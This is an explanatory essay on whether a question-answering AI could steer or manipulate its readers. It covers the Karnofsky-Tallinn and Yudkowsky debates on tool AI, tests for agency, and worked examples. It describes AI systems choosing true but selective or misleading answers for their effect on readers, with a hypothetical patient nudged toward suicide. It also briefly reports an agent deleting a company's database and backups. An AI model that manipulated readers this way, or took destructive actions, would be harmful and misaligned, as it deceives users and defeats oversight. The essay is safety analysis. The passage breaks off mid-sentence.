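# Can a superintelligent question-answering tool influence its users as an agent would, and what would stop it?

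## What separates a tool that answers from an agent that acts?

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Its advocates see it as a way to benefit from a machine far more capable than any person without letting it act, since people decide what to do with the answers. The usual objection is that people believe answers and act on them, so a system that understood its readers well enough could choose its answers for their effects. Both the proposal and the objection rest on a contrast between tools and agents. That contrast is clear enough in ordinary speech (a map is a tool, a driver is an agent), but it is less clear for a machine that only writes.

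The proposal concerns superintelligence, a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for intellects that far surpass the best human minds in many very general fields. Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague. The words "many" and "general" are needed because computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields such as arithmetic and chess.

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts a model's numerical parameters over very many examples so that the model's outputs score better. The objective is the quantity a program uses to score candidate outputs, during training or later in use. For a route planner in use, it may be travel time. For a language model in its first phase of training, it is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in a human text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an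 output and receives a number, the reward, and the training program changes the parameters so that highly rewarded outputs become more frequent. Developers decide what earns the reward, such as a won game, a passed software test or a user's approval.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts possible systems into "castes". *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) summarises them for a reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Tools differ from the other castes mainly because they are not goal-directed.

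Modest versions of these already exist. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) classes today's AI agents as genies. One of its examples is an agent that ran into a problem during a routine job in April 2026 and ended up deleting its company's database and backups. Even an AI that did an office job without supervision would count as a "sovereign".

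The castes overlap a good deal. Arbital's *Oracle* classifies oracles as genies that take only one sort of command. Bostrom thought that each caste could more or less emulate the others, and so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. For example, a person who wants a genie's results from an oracle can ask it for blueprints and do the building. He also doubted that it is as obvious as it looks which castes are safer.

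Grace suggested that two scales underlie the classification. One is goal-directedness, or how much a system acts on a set of preferences instead of reacting to stimuli or following rules without regard to consequences. The other is oversight, or how much say people keep in what the system does. The two are broadly substitutes, since a machine that people direct closely has less need to direct itself, but a system can have little of either. Grace imagines a program that reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, though nobody checks its choices and it isn't trying to reach any outcome.

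In Bostrom's account, an oracle may be a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, makes the same distinction and points out that a goal-driven oracle is not causally isolated from the world, because it receives questions and gives answers. Whether an oracle without goals could ever be very capable is disputed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that it could not, because any powerful question-answerer needs at least the goal of answering.

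"Oracle" therefore describes what a system outputs. "Tool" describes a division of labour in which the system computes and displays information or options and people do the acting. "Agent" describes how a system chooses its outputs, which an agent does based on what they will bring about. By these definitions, an oracle can also be an agent.

### Karnofsky's two sets of instructions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the contrast between tool and agent prominent in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make sure that those goals were good ones. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage in full. It describes two programs:

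- A tool calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. It then summarises the calculation for the user: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well.
- An agent calculates which action A would maximise P, given D. It then executes A.

The calculation is identical. All of the difference lies in what follows it.

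Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. According to LessWrong's entry on tool AI, the program presents its results to the user instead of driving the user to the destination. A self-driving car may run the same search with the same objective and then steer itself along the route. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

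The appeal of a tool is clearest when the search turns up a bad plan. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagined a superintelligent system that was asked to prevent human suffering and found two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. An agent would go ahead with the killing, while a tool would list both plans and people would choose the cure. But Armstrong noted that real plans would not be so clearly labelled. An efficient plan might involve running a certain algorithm, funding a particular laboratory and emailing a politician, and people could judge it only by the system's own summary. This difficulty is easy to miss with a route planner, because a line on a map needs hardly any summary.

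Karnofsky concluded that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, since neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything. His scheme settles who carries out the action. Whether it also settles why the system displays one thing rather than another depends on what goes into the score, and more precise terms are useful for that question.

### Influence, steering and manipulation

Suppose a route planner correctly shows that the coast road takes twelve minutes longer than the motorway. A driver who had meant to take the coast road reads this and takes the motorway instead. The answer has influenced her. Influence is any effect of an answer on what people believe or do, intended or not. All useful answers have some influence, since nobody would consult a planner whose output could never change a journey.

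Now suppose that two planners print this same sentence. The plain planner computes both travel times and prints the difference. It would print the same words even if drivers usually ignored such notices or did the opposite. The sponsored planner's objective is to maximize the number of cars that pass a certain restaurant on the motorway. It could print any of a dozen true sentences about scenery, tolls, roadworks and travel times, and it prints the one about the twelve minutes because drivers who read it take the motorway. This is steering, meaning influence that arises because the system selected the answer for its effect on people or events.

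Nobody could tell the planners apart from the sentence alone, because it is true in both cases and the driver reacts in the same way. The planners differ in what they would have printed if drivers had reacted differently. If drivers took a twelve-minute delay as a sign of a quiet and pleasant road, the plain planner would still report the delay, but the sponsored planner would have picked something else.

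Manipulation is steering that works by bypassing or misleading the reader's judgement, so not all steering is manipulation. If the driver cares only about time, the twelve minutes are exactly what she needs to know, and the sponsored planner has steered her by giving her a good reason. Suppose instead that the motorway charges a toll that would have changed her mind, and the planner leaves it out for that reason. She has then drawn a false conclusion from a true sentence, and the planner has manipulated her. The plain planner might also omit the toll, simply because its database lacks it. That would be an error, possibly a costly one, but not manipulation, because the planner wasn't steering her.

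### Judging agency from behaviour

Judging whether an oracle steers its users requires a way to recognise an agent, but the word has no agreed definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the confusion back at least to 1995, when the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained that nobody had found a definition everyone would accept. They distinguished a weak notion of agency (autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely reaction to the environment, and initiative towards goals) from a stronger one that adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Later researchers have tried to replace such lists with something an observer could compute.

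*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by their beliefs and goals. A falling stone is easiest to predict with Newton's laws; saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is easier to describe by its goal. Although without look-ahead search it only maps board positions to moves, "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

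Orseau and colleagues turned this into a probability. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps the history of inputs and outputs to the next output. An agent is a system that mostly takes the best available step towards some goal. An observer assembles a weighted mixture of possible devices and another of possible agents, gives the two mixtures equal credence at the start, and asks how well each one predicted what the system actually did:

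P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two mixtures assigned to the observed outputs, given the inputs. In the most general version, each device starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so simpler rules count for more.

One test of the method used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices were the roughly 10^14 tables that determine the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Each possible agent headed for one balloon, with some rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the observer was practically certain that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The observer still judged it to be an agent when it took a clumsy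 route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough.

One trial shows how much the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle moved towards one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching the first. Given the same movements, an observer who allowed agents only one fixed goal judged the triangle a device, while an observer who allowed an occasional change of goal judged it, with near certainty, an agent.

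Since the method needs only inputs and outputs, it can be applied to a log of questions and answers as well as to a path through a grid. It would classify a program that looks up boiling points in a table as a device. It might well classify a very capable oracle as an agent, for the same reason as AlphaGo's network: "it gives the true answer" is a far shorter description than billions of parameters. That result alone would not be alarming, since the goal is accuracy and has nothing to do with what readers do next. The sponsored planner is a more awkward case. Given a long enough log, an observer might find that the goal of filling a restaurant explains the planner's choice of sentences better than any rule about roads, but only if the observer had included that goal among the candidates.

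### Judging agency by what would change

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected to tests for agency that consider only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, an observer using such a test might mistake it for an agent, because its behaviour is perfect for reducing the flow of water. They also noted that when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, describing its behaviour in terms of a goal is no shorter than describing the behaviour directly.

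"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions from what it observes. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock stuck in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

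In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left yields it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and lets the mouse learn of the change through repeated trials, the two probabilities swap. The mouse starts to go left, and this change of policy identifies it as an agent.

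Further experiments separate ends from means. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for a general audience, explains that the mouse stops adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. An experimenter could run the same test on an oracle, with the reader's reaction in place of the mouse's position.

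This definition comes closest to capturing the difference between the two planners. Kenton and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that this kind of adaptation distinguishes a system's directed influence from the incidental influence a decision may have.

A less expected result of the definition is that a system that has finished learning is generally not an agent by itself. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known of the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally is not. They add that when detecting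 goal-directed behaviour, the relevant system often includes the process that created it.

A language model in daily use usually has frozen parameters, so taken alone it would generally fail the test and not count as an agent. The sponsored planner would also fail if its developers had fixed its choice of sentences last year, even though they did so by watching how drivers responded. One has to include the training process in the test to find the steering. Systems that read may be an exception. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human being in plain language that the consequences of an action have changed. The same is true of a language model, and if its answers shift when the prompt describes readers who react differently, it has adapted without any change to its parameters.

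They applied the test to recommendation systems, which only show content to people. Some researchers feared that these systems would push users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to score each recommendation by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of by real clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the user model came from. If developers built it from records of past users' behaviour, as is common, then a change in how people react to content changes the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. The system is adapting to how its content influences people, so by the test its influence on them is goal-directed. The system had looked safe in the original diagram, which left out the origin of the user model.

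The method's main limitation is that the roles it assigns depend on which variables the modeller includes in the diagram. An analyst who draws an oracle as a box that receives questions and emits answers, with no reader, has left out the variable that any steering would act on.

### Three pillars, and what "it only talks" settles

LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as a matter of degree. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base agency on three pillars and call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

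A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A scale can only show a weight. A chess-playing robot can move the pieces, and a language model connected to the internet has many more affordances, including sending emails, searching databases and running code.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. More exactly, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, when nothing in the situation requires a preference. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match the observed frequencies of its categories is not goal-directed, but doubling the weight on one category would give it a preference.

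Intelligence means acquiring and using knowledge efficiently, through learning, memory and reasoning. It lets a system that has a goal choose its actions more precisely, but it does not supply the goal.

Fornasiere and colleagues give examples but no procedure for measuring any of this, so their scheme is less of a test than the other two. It is useful for thinking about oracles because it separates two properties that the word "tool" combines. Saying that a system "only talks" is a claim about its affordances. A system that can only write is substantially limited, because it cannot send the email, run the code or turn the wheel, but it still has some affordances. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a highly intelligent and goal-directed system with no affordances at all could not affect the world. An oracle can affect it through whoever reads its answers, and how much an answer can do depends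 on that reader.

The claim does not cover goal-directedness. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a language model that has learned only to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, although text sampled from it often looks purposeful because the people it imitates have purposes. Developers can then make the model goal-directed through instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and good responses) or reinforcement learning, even though its output is still text. LawZero therefore does not rely on a narrow output channel alone, and also proposes a form of training meant to leave the system without preferences over outcomes.

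Suppose the robot in their chess example had no arm, and the engine printed its moves for a person to play. Its only affordance would be outputting text, and by Karnofsky's definition it would be a tool, but it would still pick each move because that move leads to a win.

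## Would a system without wants have any reason to manipulate?

Karnofsky thought a system without wants would have no reason to manipulate. He worked out his argument in May and June 2011, a year before his critique of the Singularity Institute, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky wrote his system out as a short program and asked Tallinn to point to the dangerous part.

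Karnofsky raised the idea of a system that only reports its findings in a phone call with Tallinn, who worried that a powerful system might still turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky replied by email with the example of arithmetic. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. If researchers understood equally well how to turn data into predictions, he argued, they could program that procedure too. The machine would then predict far better than people without rewriting its own code or deciding to acquire hardware.

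### The program and the question

Karnofsky called his system the "Google Maps AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Tallinn later defined, for this discussion, as a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. The program starts with a user's request, a fixed body of data and a fixed list of possible actions. It then takes four steps:

1. It builds a utility function from the request. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To build one, the program has to work out what the user wants, and Karnofsky asked only that it do this as well as a person would.
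2. It takes each action on the list and predicts the outcome from that action and the data.
3. It applies the utility function to the predicted outcome. If the number is the highest so far, the program keeps that action.
4. When the list runs out, it reports the action it kept. The report works like a map display: it breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

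In symbols, with D for the data and U for the utility function, the program reports

A* = the action A with the highest U(predict(A, D))

Suppose a town council asks the program for the best way to reduce deaths on a road where nine people die each year. The program predicts six deaths a year with speed cameras and four with a roundabout, so it gives the roundabout as its answer. If the council finds that too expensive, it can add a budget limit and ask again.

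Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him. This is a good question because anyone who expects the program to seize hardware or mislead its user should be able to find the instruction that would make it do so. Karnofsky could find no such instruction. A month later, he wrote that the program might suggest building another AI, but nothing in it would carry out the suggestion.

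### Why Karnofsky expected no trickery

In the 2012 critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky turned this into an argument about motive. He contrasted his tool with two kinds of oracle from earlier discussions. One was a hostile agent in a box, which its makers hoped to control by force. The other was an agent whose makers had carefully given it the wish to answer questions helpfully. Both wanted something, so their makers had to worry about whether it was the right thing. Karnofsky's tool had no "overarching want", and he considered it neither friendly nor unfriendly. He accepted that an observer could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as to any set of actions, but he denied that any such quantity drives the program and called it "a category error" to speak of the program as wanting something.

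The program's third step does maximise something, but it compares predicted outcomes and ends when it has picked an item from a list. It contains no instruction to get the user to accept the item.

Karnofsky expected that the tool would sometimes misinterpret a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one first. A program that counted only deaths might give a poor recommendation to a council that also cared about injuries. But he saw "no reason to expect" the tool to use "intentional trickery or manipulation" in displaying its results. A user could therefore hope to find an error by looking through the predictions, since nothing in the program would be working to hide it. He thought people could even use the tool to study, in safe experiments, any utility function they were considering giving to an agent.

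Some critics said that a good predictor would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that his tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, would openly recommend collecting it. Others expected AGI to come from a program that became an agent as it rewrote its own code. He replied that developers could stop such a process after a set number of rounds and take a new tool from it. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking any of them, so the approach that worked for existing software would work for AGI too.

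In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) later questioned the practice of modelling AI as the mind of a rational, utility-seeking agent. He wrote that studies of superintelligence have typically done this, although the abstraction began as an idealised model of human decision makers. If he is right, some of the deceit people expect may come from this abstraction rather than from anything in the machine.

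### Tallinn's replies

Tallinn doubted that it was easy to define a class of AI systems that maximise nothing. An oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. He proposed asking designers who believed their oracle was safe what it would do if given a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. He assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which the question had an answer, and that it might know physics better than its makers did. He wanted the designers to explain what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects.

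Karnofsky answered only that this sounded reasonable for someone worried about their oracle. His program as written shows no sign of the preference that Tallinn assumed. If it could not settle a question, it would work through its list, report the action with the best score and stop. Tallinn's test raises more concern about a system that keeps working until it is sure.

Tallinn also pointed out that practically every AI system contains subroutines written explicitly to maximise something. He thought a safe system would have to settle for "good enough", both as a whole and in each of its parts, and that programmers would find a maximiser easier to write. Karnofsky had heard this argument several times from people at the Institute, but it had never made sense to him except for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. He had a point, because the danger of a maximising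 step depends on the options it chooses among. For example, a routine that finds the largest number in a column is a harmless maximiser.

When Tallinn answered the question about the four steps directly, he named the prediction function. He suspected that the Google Maps AGI was either safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or a full oracle that seemed safe because the two of them were imagining narrow uses for it. They had stipulated that the system was an AGI and placed nearly all of its intelligence in one function. Tallinn called this function "a rug" that covered every potential problem.

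Karnofsky replied that any system that compares actions must be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it. People do this all the time, and in that sense human prediction is safe. The machine would do it by evaluating a formula on digital data, as computers already do. He also doubted that even a very intelligent system could predict people very precisely, since people are much smarter than insects and still cannot predict exactly what a given insect will do.

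The remark about insects also bears on manipulation, though neither man pursued this. A system can choose words for their effect only as well as it can predict that effect, so poor forecasts of human behaviour would limit its ability to steer people but would not eliminate it. The route planner that fills a restaurant, for example, only has to predict what drivers usually do.

### What Tallinn's estimate covers

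Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a belief, held with a probability of at least 99%, that several things would all turn out to be true, barring disruptive events such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war:

- The first AGI would be a tool of Karnofsky's kind.
- It would be free of side effects, "such as tapping into additional resources, giving manipulative answers, etc".
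- Nobody would use it to create another class of AGI, although it would be powerful enough for that.

Tallinn himself gave this scenario a probability of less than 10% just because it required so many conditions to hold, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

These figures don't estimate how likely a tool is to give honest answers. If the three conditions are treated as independent, someone who gave each a 46% chance would get just under 10% for all three together. Someone who was 90% sure that the tool would have no side effects, but gave the other two conditions only 30% each, would get a similar total of about 8%. Tallinn gave no separate probability for manipulative answers.

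Karnofsky said that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He objected to the method, because any prediction can be rephrased as a long chain of conditions, and he thought the usefulness of the Institute's own work depended on many questionable things being true. He also did not think that a tool AGI was the most likely future. He thought it more likely that narrower AI systems would make the Institute's work obsolete first, and he took seriously the possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in fifty years.

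### The tool in the wrong hands

Early in the exchange, Karnofsky called his tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-intentioned user, particularly one who let other people impose checks, and dangerous with a greedy or malicious one. If he were greedy himself, he said, he would go straight for control of the world, probably by asking for superweapons. He would not let the system loose to modify itself, since that would be dangerous for him too. He thought the first reckless person to switch on such a tool would probably win.

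Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, likewise notes that people can misuse an oracle or tool that is itself safe. Tallinn added that an ambiguous question could lead to disaster even if the user meant well. He also said that a simple loop around the program would turn it into an agent, but this point is about what people might build from a tool.

For Karnofsky, the concession counted against the Institute's research programme, since a malicious user would have no interest in making AI friendly. It also limits what his argument can show about manipulation, because a program's lack of wants protects, at most, the person who asks the question. Suppose a campaign manager asks for the leaflet that will persuade the most voters to stay at home. The program builds a utility function from the number of voters who stay at home, predicts how voters would react to each possible leaflet and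 reports the most effective one. The program has no wants and has been entirely open with its user, but it has selected a text for its effect on other people. If the best leaflet works by misleading them, the text is manipulative.

### Where the argument rests

If nothing in a system scores answers by their effects, the system does not steer anyone, so it does not manipulate anyone. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't depend on whether the system has wants. The restaurant's route planner has no longings or long-term plans, yet it steers drivers with a simple ranking of sentences. If "want" means something richer than such a ranking, a system can manipulate people without wanting anything. If it means only scoring answers by their effects, then saying that a tool has no wants assumes what its designers need to establish.

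This issue came up again in 2013, when Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and others to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of the meeting. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, described a system that would translate an English question into logical and probabilistic form, consult a large database and return an answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a system with no goals at any level would be "safe but hard to make", and guessed that it would take fifty years longer to develop than an AI with safe goals.

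Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, objected that he could hardly imagine a system that did not score alternatives and choose among them. Yudkowsky replied that the issue was whether the system scored "consequentialist things" (roughly, courses of action rated by their consequences), not whether it scored anything at all. He considered the Google Maps AGI already "immensely goal-oriented" by that standard, and his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* had classed it as a planning oracle.

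Amodei proposed a narrower test: whether the human's response to the AI is part of the AI's plans. A system seemed dangerous to him if it thought about how people would respond to what it says, instead of "factoring that out" and thinking about everything else. This test fits Karnofsky's program better than Yudkowsky's test does. The program does score consequences, but in the road example they are the consequences of building a roundabout. It would start steering users only if it scored the consequences of displaying the word "roundabout".

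The four steps do not specify which of these it scores. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that the prediction function might compute what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program output that action. Suppose the council always accepts proposals for cameras and always rejects roundabouts as too expensive. If the program scores what would happen if people carried out the action, it still compares six deaths with four and displays the roundabout. If it scores what would happen after the output, it displays the cameras, because six people would then die each year, whereas displaying the roundabout would lead to nothing being built and nine deaths a year.

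The second program has steered the council, though its utility function, loop and last line are the same as before. This may even have helped the town. But if its list of possible outputs also included the roundabout with an exaggerated forecast, and that forecast would persuade the council, this output would lead to only four deaths and would rank first. The program would then have manipulated its user without any instruction to deceive.

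Limiting the program's memory would not help. Amodei pointed out that Google Maps stores very little between requests and suggested that keeping an AI's stored state small might reduce the scope for manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that whatever caused the manipulation the first time would cause it again when the system recomputed its answer. The second road program supports his point, since it remembers nothing but would still make the same choice every time.

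Developers who wrote the prediction function themselves could specify the first reading and check that the program followed it. Karnofsky expected developers to be able to do this, because he thought people would work out how human prediction works and then program it. Steinhardt recommended a similar approach when Yudkowsky complained that "absence of manipulation" is very hard to define. He would start by listing what the system is allowed to do, so that anything people might call manipulation falls outside the list.

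But if the prediction function comes from training, nobody has written down which question it answers, and reading the four steps will not reveal it. Still, according to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, training a model purely to predict should produce a predictor and not an agent, and this has held up as models have grown much larger. The essay puts the risk that such training alone creates a coherent misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. This estimate is one researcher's judgement and does not cover models that developers train further for other purposes. It suggests that Yudkowsky's extra fifty years were too pessimistic, at least for systems that only predict.

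Karnofsky told the 2013 meeting that he had heard one good argument against his tool. The calculation behind its predictions might be too complicated for any person to read, so users would have to either trust the tool or stop using it. Anything able to explain the calculation to them might have to be an intelligent agent, which could manipulate them.

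## Can choosing an answer mean choosing its effect on the reader?

A year before the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* discussed how to explain a calculation that is too complicated for its users to read. He argued that the last line of Karnofsky's program, the instruction to report the best action, is far from trivial. When a plan is too large to show in full, something has to decide which parts the user sees and how to word them. Depending on how developers implement that line, the program may have to choose its words by predicting how they will affect the reader.

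### Four parts that nobody had designed

Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in Karnofsky's program, using the word as a technical term for parts whose workings are still unspecified. Three come from Karnofsky's own steps and would infer the user's wishes, predict outcomes and explain the result. Yudkowsky added the fourth, a planner that finds a good action without trying every possible one. Karnofsky's program tries them all, which is impossible for hard problems. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. In Yudkowsky's example, the Rubik's Cube, anybody can count the moves in a given solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. For open-ended problems, he expected a planner to return a good plan rather than the best one. Which good plan it returned would depend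 partly on which plans its search method could produce most easily.

This makes the explanation more important. If the program could guarantee that its plan was the best by a standard the user had approved, she might accept the plan without reading it. Without that guarantee, she has to judge the plan itself, using only what the program shows her.

### Why a report needs a selection rule

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, illustrates the problem. Suppose it tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game, and the player asks why. The complete answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position rated by a formula. Reading one sequence per second without a break, the player would need about 32 years for each billion. Yudkowsky's other example was a program that names a DNA sequence and claims the resulting protein will cure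 cancer. People could not confirm by their own reasoning that the protein folds as the program says.

They could still check the answer without an explanation, by making the protein and testing it in a laboratory. But nobody can run a trial of a plan to reorganise a country's economy before adopting it, so for plans like that, people depend much more on the explanation.

Yudkowsky imagined that after users had to take a dozen answers on faith, they would ask the developers to score plans for being understandable as well. That would change what the program computes. Whether a text is understandable depends on who is reading it, so the program would have to estimate how the reader will understand it. Yudkowsky tried to define "describe the consequences to the user" mathematically. In his version, the program would model the user and the world, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match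 the world after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis, so it would be scoring its explanations as well as its plans.

Developers could try a cruder measure that doesn't refer to a reader, such as a limit on sentence length or a list of permitted words. But a program could satisfy such a rule with short, simple sentences that explain nothing. To get a measure closer to what people mean by "understandable", developers have to specify more about the reader.

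### The patient who hears that he will die

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example simplified from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that he won't get rid of it and will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by killing himself. The disease will then be gone at no cost, and the program counts the task as completed.

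The example was meant to show what might happen if a program's preferences covered the accuracy of the predictions it explained, and not just how good the outcome was for the patient. Yudkowsky also considered a program whose preferences covered only good outcomes, which might tell the user a useful falsehood, like the exaggerated forecast for the roundabout. A program that scored the user's happiness would have an incentive to persuade the user to take drugs. He argued that each of these preferences sounds harmless in English but goes wrong in a different way, though he did not claim that any of the failures was certain.

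Some readers of *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* disputed whether the program's answer to the patient was accurate. One objected that it had predicted death from the disease, not death from reading the prediction. Another replied that it had said only that the patient would not get rid of the disease and would die. The second reader is right about the literal wording, but any patient would take it to mean that the disease would kill him, so the program could deceive him without stating anything false.

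The example is flawed because the answer says the patient will not get rid of his disease, yet the program scores the disease's disappearance as a success. The example also depends on a forecast that comes true because somebody reads it, which is a separate problem from choosing how to present settled facts. A case with fixed facts shows the effect of the scoring rule more clearly.

### Three true answers and three objectives

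Suppose a patient asks a medical program whether she should take a tablet that lowers cholesterol. In this invented case, 20 out of 100 people like her have a heart attack or stroke within ten years if they don't take it, compared with 14 out of 100 if they do. The tablet gives 5 in 100 muscle pain. The program is considering three answers:

- **A (plain)** gives her all of these figures in everyday words.
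- **B (one-sided)** tells her that the tablet prevents three in ten heart attacks and strokes.
- **C (reassuring)** tells her that even without the tablet, 80 out of 100 people like her have no heart attack or stroke in ten years.

All three are true. Preventing 6 of 20 cases is the same as preventing three in ten, and if 20 people in 100 fall ill, 80 do not.

The program predicts three results for each answer. Accuracy is the percentage of factual questions about her risk and the tablet that she would answer correctly after reading it. Outcome is the percentage chance that she would take the tablet for the full ten years, which the developers regard as the good result. Satisfaction is the rating out of ten she would give the answer.

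| Answer | Accuracy of her beliefs | Outcome | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 90 | 50 | 6 |
| B: one-sided | 70 | 80 | 7 |
| C: reassuring | 40 | 30 | 9 |
| **Answer with the highest score** | **A** | **B** | **C** |

The columns differ only in the objective, and each objective leads to a different answer. The patient, the facts and the program's knowledge are the same in every column.

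A program that maximises the outcome prints B because B gets more people to take the tablet. It leaves out the muscle pain and the size of her original risk for the same reason. This is manipulation, even if the developers are right that she would be better off with the tablet, because she bases her decision on a benefit that looks larger than it is. A program that maximises satisfaction prints C, and the patient leaves happy but badly informed. A developer who chose satisfaction as a convenient measure of quality would get this result without intending it.

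Combining the objectives doesn't necessarily help. If accuracy and outcome count equally, A gets an average of 70 and B gets 75, so the program still prints the one-sided answer. With a weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on outcome, A wins only if

90w + 50(1 − w) > 70w + 80(1 − w)

which means that w must be greater than 0.6. Developers who didn't know how patients react to each answer would have no way of knowing in advance that an equal weighting was too low.

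A ban on false statements would not solve the problem either, because it would not exclude any of these answers. The program could still choose which truths to tell. If there are 20 relevant facts and room for three, it can choose among 1,140 sets and put each set in six orders, which makes 6,840 possible answers before it varies any wording. Most would have similar effects on the reader, but a program that can predict those effects needs to find only one answer that works. A fact-checker who examined that answer sentence by sentence would find nothing false.

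The accuracy objective gives the best result here, but it also selects the answer for its effect on the reader. In the strict sense it steers her, towards true beliefs. Good teachers do this too, and it isn't manipulation when it works by giving her reasons she can assess. However, an objective that scores her beliefs does not require the program to tell the truth. Suppose 20 out of 100 people like her will fall ill, and she always halves any medical risk she is told. If the program tells her 40, she will believe 20, so the false figure will score higher than the true one. Developers who use this objective therefore need a separate rule that every statement must be true.

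### Printing an answer without predicting the reader

A fourth rule keeps the patient's reactions out of the calculation. The program ranks the facts by a fixed measure, such as how many people in 100 each one affects, and prints them in a fixed template:

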